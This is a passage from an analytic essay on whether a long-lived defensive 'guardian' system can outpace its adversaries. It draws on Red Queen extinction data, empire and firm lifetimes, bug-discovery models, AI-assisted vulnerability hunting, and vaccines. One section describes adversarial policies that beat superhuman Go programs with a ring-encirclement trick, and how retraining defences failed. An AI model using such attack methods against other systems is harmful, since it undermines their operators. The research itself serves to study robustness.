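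This was surprising, because natural selection should make a lineage better adapted the longer it lasts. Van Valen answered that its competitors, predators and parasites evolve too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to keep in the same place. OxfordStrat's *Leigh Van Valen* quotes his comparison with a zero-sum game, in which one species can gain only what others lose, and the most important adversary changes from time to time. In terms of the growth-rate condition, the average species improves exactly as fast as the average threat to it.

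Under Van Valen's law, a taxon's risk of extinction does not depend on its age, but the risk can still differ between periods. His plots combine taxa that lived at different times, so a line can be straight even if extinctions came in bursts. For a single guardian, age and date advance together. If all its rivals became more dangerous in some century, its hazard would rise, and this rise could not be predicted from the law.

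Later work has kept much of the pattern but changed the explanation. The hoofed mammals discussed in the first section still show a chance of extinction that doesn't depend on age. But fossil taxa also tend to spread, peak and then dwindle, and one would expect a dwindling taxon to be closer to extinction. Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth (2017) addressed this conflict in *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's hypothesis*, finding that competition mainly affects when a taxon peaks, while changes in the physical environment mainly affect when it dies out. If they are right, rivals stop a taxon from expanding, but something closer to a random threat usually causes its extinction. The constant hazard of extinction would then be due less to an arms race than Van Valen supposed.

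### Empires, states and firms

Researchers have drawn the same kind of plot for human institutions. Samuel Arbesman (2011) examined 41 ancient empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, and found that their lifetimes fitted a constant hazard, with an average of about 220 years. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test with 168 empires from the past five thousand years and found an average lifetime of 298 years. A constant hazard would give a median of 207 years, and the actual median was 210, so empires had not become safer as they aged. Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, reports that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE also ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years.

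Using a larger sample, Scheffer and colleagues (2023) found instead, in *The vulnerability of aging states*, that a premodern state's risk of ending rose during its first two centuries and then levelled off. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) puts the sample at 324 states over five millennia, and Resilience reports that a second database of 291 societies gave a similar result. States age much less than people, whose risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. Some states lasted for millennia after their risk stopped rising. Harper, in *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, found stronger ageing among civilisations between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE, whose survival curve resembled that of humans, with most deaths coming late.

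Part of the conflict may come from sample size, since 41 empires are too few to show a gradual change in the hazard. Ciliberti's 168 comfortably passed a standard test for a constant hazard, but he notes that this doesn't prove the hazard is constant. Definitions also matter, since his data count Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Scheffer and colleagues' result seems more trustworthy because it comes from more cases and appears in two databases. It isn't very reassuring for a guardian, because the risk stayed high after it levelled off.

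Companies provide the largest sample. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) followed more than 25,000 firms listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009 in *The mortality of companies*. A firm's risk of dying was nearly constant with age, and half the firms disappeared within about ten years, whatever their line of business. The researchers counted a firm as dead when it stopped reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions made up 45% of the deaths, while bankruptcies and liquidations made up only 8%. The risk was roughly constant both for mergers and acquisitions and for all other deaths.

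The fit was worse for the shortest and longest lifespans. Fewer firms died in their first years on the market than a constant hazard predicts, perhaps because they had just raised money. A hazard of 10% a year also implies that of a hundred million companies, about 4,500 would reach 100 years and none would reach 200, yet several companies have lasted for centuries. The Japanese firm Kongo Gumi, supposedly the oldest in the world, dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

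Richmond and Roehner (2022), in *On the Mortality of Companies*, tracked firms from their founding instead of their stock market listing. Among American start-ups from 1947 to 1954, the hazard followed the k/t form from the first section, at about 0.48/t with t in years, over roughly ten years of data. More recent start-ups also became safer with age, though more slowly, until they were 20 to 30 years old. For older companies, they found a rising hazard, but they used only 53 large British firms, all of which had left the main London share index, and counted takeovers as deaths. Leaving out the survivors makes risk seem to rise with age, because every firm in such a sample has died by the age the longest-lived one reached.

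| Source | Sample | How risk changed with age |
|---|---|---|
| Van Valen | 25,000 taxa | Constant within each group |
| Arbesman | 41 ancient empires | Constant |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires | Constant |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 premodern states, and 291 societies in a second database | Rose for 200 years, then level |
| Daepp and colleagues | Over 25,000 listed firms | Nearly constant |
| Richmond and Roehner | American start-ups | Fell for 20 to 30 years |
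| Richmond and Roehner | 53 large British firms | Rose |

### What else could produce a constant hazard

The lifetimes are weak evidence that anything with intelligent or evolving rivals faces a constant hazard, or that a guardian would, because purely random events such as radioactive decay also produce a constant hazard.

Ciliberti mentions that other scholars attribute the constant hazard of empires to Red Queen competition between them. His own model suggests that large empires usually fall to rare outside events, such as a massive invasion, a major climate crisis or a natural catastrophe. An invasion is a strategic threat and the other two are random, but all three can produce the same constant hazard. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked with Scheffer, thinks that such events are often only triggers, and that the condition of the society determines whether they bring it down. Separating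 these explanations would require observing the hazard when rivals stop improving. The hazard should fall if it comes from an arms race, whereas the rate of droughts would stay the same.

A mixed population can also produce a straight line even though its members are ageing. Demographers call an individual's risk of death relative to others in the same population frailty. *Frailty or resilience*, a study of health inequality in medieval London, warns that hidden differences in frailty distort the pattern of deaths. The frail die first, so the survivors at each age are hardier than the original group, and this can offset the effect of ageing on the death rate.

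The two effects can even cancel exactly. Suppose every empire's risk doubles every 208 years, but empires differ in frailty, with many robust ones and a few very fragile ones. If frailty follows an exponential distribution, then even though every empire is ageing, the population as a whole will show a constant hazard and an average lifetime of 300 years, very close to what Ciliberti found.

Mixing fragile and robust civilisations can also make risk appear to fall. If half of all civilisations have a hazard of 10% a century and the other half 0.1%, the average hazard starts at about 5%. Five thousand years later nearly all the fragile ones have gone, and the average among the survivors is 0.17%, though no civilisation has become safer. Once the fragile ones have gone, the average will hardly fall further. A guardian with a long record of survival has good reason to think it is one of the robust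 ones, but this doesn't mean its own hazard is falling.

The comparison with a guardian is also doubtful because none of these species, states or firms had a permanent lead over its rivals. Competitors can't all improve faster than one another, so a large sample mostly shows what happens when g_d and g_a are about equal. We can't use it to estimate the hazard faced by a defender that keeps outgrowing everyone else. The records do count against the idea that a lead maintains itself. Rome and Venice both eventually fell, though each had lasted more than a thousand years, long enough to accumulate wealth, experience and allies.

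## Whether the supply of weaknesses runs out

Under the growth-rate condition, an attacker's capability can keep rising forever, but a break-in also requires a weakness, and a system may have only a limited number of them. If a guardian repaired each flaw as soon as it was found, and the repairs added few new ones, its opponents would eventually have none left to find, however capable they became. But if every change to the guardian added new flaws, the supply would never run out, and the hazard would depend on how often the guardian changed.

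### How testing removes flaws

When engineers run a program on random inputs and fix every bug that turns up, the program improves slowly. In the 1980s Adams studied the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found that the failure rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of testing so far. If each bug caused a failure once in a thousand tests, improvement would be much faster, because every further thousand tests would remove 63% of the remaining bugs, and the program would soon be nearly perfect.

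Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, trace this to the great differences between bugs. Let E be the chance that a given bug causes a failure in any one test. The bug survives t tests with probability e⁻ᴱᵗ, so on average it adds E times e⁻ᴱᵗ to the failure rate. The failure rate of the whole program is then

$$h(t) = \sum_i E_i\, e^{-E_i t}$$

After t tests, the testers have almost certainly found any bug with E far above 1/t, and bugs with E far below 1/t rarely cause failures. Most failures therefore come from bugs with E close to 1/t, whatever t is. Each bug adds at most about 0.37/t to the expected failure rate, so the expected failure rate of a program that starts with N bugs is at most about 0.37N/t.

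For example, suppose a program has 23 bugs that each show up between once in a hundred and once in a thousand tests, another 23 that each show up between once in a thousand and once in ten thousand, and so on. Then k is about 10. After 10,000 tests the program fails about once in a thousand tests, and after 100,000 it fails about once in ten thousand. Finding the next 23 bugs always takes ten times as much testing as finding the last 23.

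This is the k/t hazard from the first section, under which the chance of survival slowly tends to zero. The failure rate of a program with finitely many bugs can't follow k/t forever, because it falls exponentially once testers have found nearly all of even the rarest bugs. In a large program, reaching that point may take far more testing than anyone can do.

The formula also assumes that the tests are random. Brady and colleagues describe what happens when they aren't. A team of testers improves a program quickly and then stops finding many bugs. When somebody with different habits takes over, they often find a number of important bugs within a short time. The first team's results were very little evidence about the parts of the program that it had never exercised. An attacker is also a new tester, and deliberately looks where the others did not.

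### Paddy and Brian

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) used the same mathematics to argue that attackers have a large built-in advantage. In his example, Windows 2000 contains a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to steal a list of informers. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian works for the army and has to find each bug before Paddy does. With the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, he can do ten million hours of testing a year.

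With a million bugs in the program, a tester finds one every thousand hours on average. Paddy finds about one a year. Brian does ten thousand times as much work and finds about 10,000, but that is 1% of the total, so there is only a 1% chance that he has found Paddy's bug and can keep him out. Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but finding that many would take a hundred million hours. The corrected figures make Brian's position even worse.

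A guardian can wait longer than Brian, and over a long enough period Brian's work does pay off. If he fixes everything he finds and nobody adds new bugs, half of them will be gone after about 70 years, and Paddy will then need two years to find one. Suppose Paddy searches for a hours a year and Brian for d. For any particular bug, the chance that Paddy gets there first is a/(a + d), which is the contest function with m = 1. This holds for easy and difficult bugs alike, as long as each bug is equally difficult for both men. The number of bugs that Paddy can expect to find first, over all time, is therefore

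$$N \cdot \frac{a}{a+d}$$

With Anderson's figures, Brian wins in the end, but only after about 100 break-ins. A guardian that a single break-in could destroy would need the expected number to be far below one. To bring it down to 0.01, the guardian would have to search a hundred million times as much as its opponents if there were a million flaws, or ten thousand times as much if there were a hundred. A finite supply of flaws keeps the cumulative hazard finite, but that hazard can still be far too large to survive.

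Anderson considers several ways out of the trap, all of which make N smaller. Perhaps only 1% of bugs matter for security, though Paddy could make up for that by recruiting a hundred volunteers. A single change may also remove a whole class of bugs. If half of all bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, a new compiler might eliminate that half. Or engineers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to find every bug in it. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this, because it would make work harder for the developers whose applications sell the product. A guardian that wrote its own software would not face that commercial pressure.

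Better tools don't automatically give the defender an advantage. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) finds that, under the k/t law, publishing source code helps attackers and defenders equally. Suppose, similarly, that a new tool makes everyone's searches ten times faster. The defender removes more flaws, so each later test is only a tenth as likely to reveal one, but the attacker can run ten times as many tests and so finds flaws at the same rate as before.

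The guardian does benefit from searching for weaknesses more than its opponents do. If it searches d/a times as much, its hazard from them is about ka/(dt). With k = 10 and a thousandfold advantage, this is 0.01/t, which gives an 85% chance of lasting a billion years, as calculated earlier.

### Whether real programs run out of flaws

Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004) examined four operating systems and found no convincing decline in the rate of discovery of security flaws in three of them. This is discouraging for defenders, because if people are finding flaws as fast as ever after years of repairs, they have presumably removed only a small part of the supply.

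In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They traced each of the 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 back to the version of the code that introduced it, and found that 87 had been there from the start. People reported 58 of these original flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. Half of the reported original flaws had survived at least 2.6 years.

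Ozment and Schechter also fitted seven models of reliability growth to the data, and only one described it acceptably. In that model, the rate of discovery eventually falls roughly in inverse proportion to time. The fitted rate fell from 0.051 flaws a day to 0.024 over the seven and a half years, and halving it again would take about another 14 years. They used the same model to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws. That estimate is shaky because, in this model, discoveries slow down but their total number has no upper limit.

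The reports might also have declined because researchers lost interest in the old code. The number of reports depends on how hard people look and how skilled they are, and Ozment and Schechter had no data on either.

The other 53 flaws arrived with code that the developers added or changed during the study. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD up to 2020 and added the Firefox web browser from 2011 to 2020. In both programs, the number of known flaws per line of code fell over time. In newly written code, that number rose and fell between releases without steady improvement. Programmers had not become reliably better at writing new code, even though old code had become safer. Recent releases also look safer than they are, since people haven't had time to find their flaws. Half of OpenBSD's flaws lasted more than 477 days, and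 a tenth lasted more than seven years.

Brady and colleagues had predicted that new code would cause most failures. Suppose a program has an old part tested for a million hours and a new part tested for a thousand, and both have the same k and get equal use. The new part will cause a thousand times as many failures as the old one. Reusing well-tested parts makes a program more reliable, but new code limits the gain.

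Attackers also keep flaws to themselves. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-days for the RAND Corporation in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, using the records of a private group that researched such flaws. On average, 6.9 years passed between the group's discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. According to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017), a quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. If the chance of disclosure never changed as a flaw aged, the same average would give 2.0 and 9.6 years, so that chance depended little on how long a flaw had already been secret.

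Ablon and Bogart put the chance that someone else would find the same flaw at about 5.7% a year. The group's stock of flaws hardly overlapped with everyone else's discoveries, as one would expect if the supply was large compared with the amount of searching. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the sample was small and may not have been typical. The study's records also show when a flaw became public, but not how often a hostile intelligence service finds the same flaw and keeps quiet, which a defender would most like to know.

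### The surge of 2026

Until recently, the search for flaws relied largely on human experts and on fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what crashes it. In 2026, language models became good enough to read source code, identify a possible flaw and write a test that confirms it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that a search of its Firefox browser with one of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6, led to repairs of 22 flaws. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, then identified 271 more, all of which Mozilla fixed in a single release in April.

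Mozilla argues that this favours defenders in the long run. Attackers used to benefit from flaws that an expert could find with months of work but a machine could not, and that advantage disappears once machines can find them all cheaply. Mozilla says it has seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It doesn't expect future models to discover entirely new kinds, because people designed Firefox so that people could reason about it. Mozilla concludes that the "defects are finite" and expects defenders to find them all.

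Mozilla's follow-up, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. Two of the flaws it published were 15 and 20 years old. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as highly serious, although an attacker would usually have to combine several to take over a computer. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla acknowledged that there were still more flaws to find.

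An example from Firefox supports Anderson's point about removing whole classes of flaw. Outside researchers had previously escaped from the browser's protected area by tampering with certain shared objects in its more privileged part. Mozilla responded by making those objects unalterable by default, rather than fixing each escape separately. The logs show that the AI tried this route many times and failed.

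The jump from 22 flaws to 271 is a reason to be cautious about the claim that the supply is nearly exhausted. Mozilla improved its methods and changed models between the two searches, but the sequence still resembles Brady's story of the second tester. If the older search had begun to find less, engineers who relied on it alone might have concluded that Firefox was almost free of flaws. Likewise, if a model has found only familiar kinds of flaws, there may still be other kinds that a successor could find by searching differently.

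Elsewhere, finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI and found that the share exploited by attackers had stayed near 1.4%. The average flaw is therefore about as likely to be exploited as before, but attackers exploit about twice as many. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports VulnCheck's count of a public ledger of flaws found by Anthropic's AI. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers.

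### When both sides search harder

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe offered a theory of such surges in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). They argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, this tends to help the attacker at first and the defender later. One of their examples is a ground invasion. If both armies are tiny, the defender can't cover the border, and a few more soldiers on each side mainly improve the attacker's chance of getting through a gap. If both are large enough, the defender can cover the whole border.

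The argument works in much the same way for software. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, all equally hard to find, and both sides search it independently with equal effort. Let x be the number of times that a search with this effort would come across any given flaw on average. Each side then misses a given flaw with probability e⁻ˣ. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, and the expected number of these is

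$$100\,(1-e^{-x})\,e^{-x}$$

| Effort on each side (x) | Flaws that only the attacker has found | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

When effort is low, the two sides find different flaws, so the attacker's discoveries stay useful, but when it is high, both find nearly everything, and the defender has already repaired what the attacker finds. Both sides' effort would have to increase greatly before a guardian benefited. In the table, an attacker who needs only one flaw is better off at an effort of 5 than at 0.001, a five-thousandfold increase.

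This result depends on the flaws being about equally hard to find. If they follow the k/t law, with as many in each tenfold range of difficulty as in the next, both sides keep finding rarer flaws as they search harder. With k = 10, the attacker has about seven usable flaws at every level of effort, until the search reaches the rarest flaws in the system. Garfinkel and Dafoe's later phase begins only then. Their argument is therefore compatible with Anderson's claim that better tools help both sides equally. The disagreement over AI is largely about whether there is a limit to how hard a flaw can be to find. Mozilla thinks there is, at least in software that people can understand.

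The figures for 2026 fit the early phase for most software. Discoveries have doubled, the number of exploited flaws has probably risen with them, and repairs are lagging. Firefox may be further along, since Mozilla repaired the flaws as fast as it found them, but a single month of record repairs can't show that it is, because a better tool would raise the count in either phase. A long decline in discoveries while the tools kept improving would be stronger evidence.

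The table also leaves out the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. Anderson mentions that IBM used to fix a bug in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported it. Even a prompt fix can help attackers for a while, because it may show them where the flaw was before everyone has installed the update. This is why Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months. A guardian that could update all its own machines at once would avoid much of this problem, though the update itself could be faulty.

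### A blind spot in Go programs

A guardian would probably consist largely of trained neural networks, which nobody writes line by line. Engineers who find a weakness in ordinary software can usually find the faulty lines and change them. In a neural network, the cause may be spread over millions of numbers, and the usual remedy is further training, which can change how the system behaves in other situations too.

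Wang and colleagues tested how robust such a system is in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Go is a board game in which two players try to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a program that had learned mostly by playing against itself, was far better at Go than any human. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings. The second program won without playing Go well, and human amateurs could easily beat it.

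The attacker's main trick was to let KataGo surround some of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own, then gradually surround that ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late, and lost many stones at once. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. The method also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never trained against, so several independently built systems shared the weakness.

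KataGo had played millions of games without learning to defend against this attack, because its strong opponents had no reason to play so strangely. A system can therefore be far better than its opponent overall and still lose nearly every game. A guardian's superior intelligence doesn't by itself rule out such a weakness.

Once researchers knew about the ring, they tried to remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences. One trained KataGo on positions people had constructed to illustrate the attack. Another alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, over many rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the original design caused the weakness. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

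Most of the successful new attacks were further variations on the ring. This suggests that the programs had one persistent weakness rather than an endless variety of unrelated ones. The defenders could not remove it by training on examples, because the programs learned to recognise particular rings without learning whatever general fact about rings a human player understands. Whether the supply of weaknesses looks inexhaustible depends on whether each variation counts as a separate flaw, but a guardian would remain vulnerable either way until somebody repaired the underlying cause.

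The attacker in these experiments had unusual advantages. It could play KataGo as often as it liked, and KataGo's network stayed the same while the attacker learned. A guardian could restrict access to itself, watch for someone losing thousands of strange games in a row, and change its behaviour after a defeat. But since the attack also worked on other programs, an opponent might practise on a similar system instead. Go itself, however, favours the defender, because its rules never change and everything on the board is visible. Researchers have found that size alone doesn't reliably make language models resistant to attack, although larger models tend to gain more from training against attacks.

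### An arms race between programs

Training against many different opponents may produce more general robustness. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Digital Red Queen* using Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The warriors share one memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and the computer runs one instruction from each in turn. Because the computer doesn't distinguish programs from data, a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code and make it crash. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions through the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for the opponent before attacking.

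The researchers used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write warriors and suggest changes to them. A simulator then ran the battles and kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, as well as the best overall, because a weak but unusual program is sometimes a step towards a strong one. The search did noticeably worse without this variety.

A preliminary experiment ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 steps per search. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied with 96% of the human warriors, but the average program beat or tied with only 28%. As in Go, it was much easier to find a program that could beat one particular opponent than one that was good in general.

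The main experiment introduced an arms race. It started with a single warrior and, in each round, searched for a new one that could defeat the champions of all previous rounds. The experiment repeated this process from 96 starting points and tested the champions against 317 human warriors that had played no part in it. On average, later champions beat or tied with more of these human warriors than earlier ones did. One of the best champions beat 80% of them and tied with another 4%.

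Champions from different starting points also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the way eyes evolved separately in mammals and insects. But the trend was weak and appeared only when many runs were averaged. According to the fitted curve, the behaviour would take an exponentially large number of rounds to settle completely. The design also caused part of the slowdown within each run, because each new champion made up a smaller share of the opposition than the last.

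Some sets of three champions formed a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Such cycles are a danger for a guardian that prepares only for its latest opponent, because fixing a weakness to one attack may bring back a weakness to an older one. When each new warrior faced as many as ten earlier champions instead of only the most recent, the number of cycles fell by 77%. A guardian can get the same benefit by recording every past attack and testing each new version of itself against all of them.

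The experiment supports the view that an arms race can make a defender generally more robust. It doesn't show that the final champions had few weaknesses left, because the researchers measured robustness against existing human programs. On a comparable test, the Go defences held off some known attacks, but they failed when somebody trained a new attacker against them. A better test of whether weaknesses were running out would be to run a new search against each late champion, using the same 1,000 steps that were enough to match nearly every human warrior.

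### How to recognise a finite supply

If a guardian's changes introduce r new flaws per century, and it searches for them at the rate d while its opponents search at the rate a, then once the old flaws are gone its hazard settles at

$$h = r\cdot\frac{a}{a+d}$$

If ten new flaws appear each century and the guardian has a thousandfold advantage over attackers in searching for them, the hazard is 1% per century, and the guardian lasts 10,000 years on average. Searching harder by a fixed factor extends its average life by the same factor, but the hazard, though lower, is still constant over time.

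The most direct test of whether the supply is finite would be to stop changing a system and keep searching it with the same effort. If the flaws are finite, the rate of discovery will eventually fall faster than k/t. If people keep changing the system, it helps to record when each newly discovered flaw first appeared. When a finite stock is running down, the discoveries are mostly old flaws and there are fewer each year, but if changes keep adding flaws, recent ones continue to turn up at a steady rate. OpenBSD showed both patterns, as discoveries in its original code declined while later additions contained another 53 flaws.

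The overlap between two independent searches can be used to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws, another finds 100, and 50 appear on both lists. The first team found half of the flaws on the second team's list, so it has presumably found half of all the flaws, which puts the total at 400. Together the teams have found 250, leaving about 150 undiscovered. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, and it leaves out any flaw that neither team's methods could detect. For example, two teams of strong Go players might have searched KataGo's games for years without trying the ring attack that beat it.

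Occasional faulty repairs add little to the supply of flaws. If one repair in twenty creates a new flaw, a thousand original flaws lead to about 1,053 repairs in total. The supply becomes endless only if each repair creates at least one new flaw on average. Additions and improvements are a greater danger because they have no natural end. Mozilla also warns that AI may write code too complicated for people to understand. New flaws could then become harder to find as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

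A guardian could try to stop the supply by never changing, but then it couldn't respond to a new kind of opponent, and it would eventually have to change anyway to replace its hardware. It could instead search each change for flaws before any opponent can see it. Mozilla plans an early version of this, with AI examining every change to Firefox as programmers submit it. If a private search would find each new flaw ten times on average, only about one flaw in 22,000 gets past it. For the hazard to keep falling, the guardian would still have to keep making its searches more thorough or its changes rarer. If the guardian is a neural network, each round of retraining could change the whole system, and the guardian would have to search all of it again.

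## Cases where defence has outpaced attack

Defenders sometimes stay ahead of opponents that adapt. Smallpox is gone, the measles vaccine still works after more than sixty years, and nobody has ever found a 128-bit encryption key by trying all the possibilities. A guardian's designers would want to know what these contests had in common, and whether the same advantages would hold against an opponent that plans. (The cases are mostly successes, so they show how a defender can win, but not how often it happens.)

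### Drugs and vaccines

Six years after doctors began using penicillin, most samples of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in British hospitals were resistant to it. Viruses evolve drug resistance just as readily, and resistance to influenza and herpes drugs appeared within a few years of their approval. Vaccines also put strong evolutionary pressure on pathogens, but most vaccines have kept working for decades. In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, Kennedy and Read (2017) attribute this contrast to two differences in how drugs and vaccines work.

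Vaccines prepare the immune system to attack an infection from the start, when it usually consists of a few viruses or bacteria. These multiply for hours or days before the person falls ill, and patients normally take a drug only once they have symptoms, when the pathogens are numerous, varied and able to spread. In monkeys, measles vaccination reduced the amount of virus at least a thousandfold. Fewer pathogens produce fewer mutants, and a slightly resistant mutant gains little from surviving a day longer if the infection never grows large enough to spread.

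Timing matters even when the drug is the same. HIV routinely evolves resistance to zidovudine when infected patients take it alone. But when health workers took zidovudine straight after an accidental exposure, it cut their risk of infection fivefold.

Vaccines also often train the immune system to recognise several proteins, each at several places, while a drug often blocks a single step in a pathogen's chemistry. After a tetanus booster, healthy people have about 100 different antibodies against the toxin, and each person has a different set. A mutant must therefore evade many antibodies to survive in one person, and may meet a different set in the next. In the laboratory, measles and polio viruses can escape a single antibody, but the vaccines against both still work. This suggests that the viruses can change, but that the number of targets stops them from escaping the vaccines.

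The vaccines that pathogens have evolved past lacked one or both of these advantages. Vaccines against Marek's disease stopped chickens from falling ill but let the virus multiply and spread, and it evolved past two generations of them. Protection against hepatitis B depends almost entirely on one site of nine amino acids, and any of several single mutations can evade it. One pneumococcus strain covered by a vaccine escaped by acquiring another strain's genes for a different outer coat. This changed many of the vaccine's targets at once, so in effect the targets shared a vulnerability.

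Kennedy and Read acknowledge that vaccines may exist mainly for pathogens with little capacity to change. HIV and malaria vary a great deal, which is partly why vaccines against them have been hard to develop. Influenza regularly evolves past its vaccine, and would keep changing even if nobody were vaccinated. Kennedy and Read's 2020 paper, *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*, proposed using samples from the trials to look for early signs of resistance to the new vaccines. The virus did later evolve variants that infected vaccinated people much more easily. This fits their explanation, because most of those vaccines targeted a single protein and did not fully prevent transmission.

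### Three HIV drugs at once

*Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021) reports that resistance to the first HIV drugs evolved in nearly every patient within six months. In 1995 doctors began to give three drugs together. Each drug can shrink the virus population on its own, and a mutation that defeats one drug does not defeat the others, so a virus with only one such mutation should still die out.

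Suppose each of the three mutations has a chance of 10⁻⁵ of arising whenever the virus copies itself, independently of the others. The chance that a single copy acquires all three is

$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-15}$$

An untreated patient makes roughly ten billion new viruses a day. About 100,000 of them would have any particular one of these mutations, but a virus with all three would appear only about once in 270 years. This estimate is very sensitive to the mutation rate. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* (Pennings, 2012) uses a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which would make the triple mutant 125 times as common and produce one about every two years. Treatment lengthens the wait by greatly reducing the number of viruses.

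The calculation applies only if the virus needs all three mutations at once. If a virus with one mutation can already grow, its descendants multiply until most of the population has that mutation, and then they need only the next one. Each mutation takes about 100,000 copies on average, so all three take about 300,000 copies instead of a million billion. Similarly, a thief facing a lock with three dials of 100,000 positions each has 10¹⁵ combinations to try, but needs at most 300,000 tries if each dial clicks at the right position.

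HIV often evolved resistance to one drug in a combination without becoming resistant to the others. In one trial of triple therapy, 79 of 327 patients had resistant virus within two years. The virus resisted all three drugs in only eight of them, and in 35 it resisted only lamivudine. Pennings cites similar figures for 4,306 British patients, of whom 13% had some resistance after two years and 1% had resistance to three classes of drug.

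Feder and colleagues suggest that the drugs don't always act together, because some reach certain parts of the body better than others do and some fade faster after a missed dose. When only one drug is present, no other drug stops a virus that resists it. Pennings proposes instead that one mutation may be just enough for the virus to grow even when the other two drugs are working. By her estimate, such a mutant leaves 1.017 offspring on average under triple therapy, compared with 1.54 when the patient takes only the drug nevirapine. With an average so close to one, most mutants die out by chance. If she is right, combined therapy works mainly by keeping the population small, so that few mutations arise.

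Combination therapy turned HIV from a fatal disease into a chronic one. Among 2,692 patients in British Columbia who started it between 1996 and 2005, the yearly risk of new drug resistance fell roughly exponentially after the first year, although it was still above zero after five years. If a risk kept falling this way, its total over all future time would be finite, as a guardian's must be for it to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. Ten years of data can't show that the decline would continue, and part of it may have occurred because the patients at highest risk developed resistance first.

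### Smallpox

Smallpox vaccines worked for almost two centuries, until the disease was eradicated. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Kennedy and Read explain that eradication was possible because no strain able to spread between vaccinated people ever emerged. It also helped that the virus had no animal hosts and that its rash made cases easy to find.

A defender that eradicates its opponent doesn't have to stay ahead of it forever, because the opponent gets a limited number of chances to evade the defence. Suppose 1,000 people have smallpox and, because of vaccination, each case causes half a new case on average. The next rounds have 500 cases, then 250, and so on, bringing the total to about 2,000. If each infection had a one in ten million chance of producing a strain that evades the vaccine, the risk over the whole outbreak would be 0.02%. But if vaccination merely held the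 disease at 1,000 cases, with a new round every two weeks, such a strain would be more likely than not to appear within about 270 years.

However, people can undo an eradication. In 1978, smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham killed a medical photographer. Two official laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep the virus. In 2017, Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had bought from a company.

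### Longer keys

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key. An attacker without the key can try every possible key, but a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work while adding very little to the defender's. AES, the standard modern cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore requires 40% more rounds but makes an exhaustive search 2¹²⁸ times as long.

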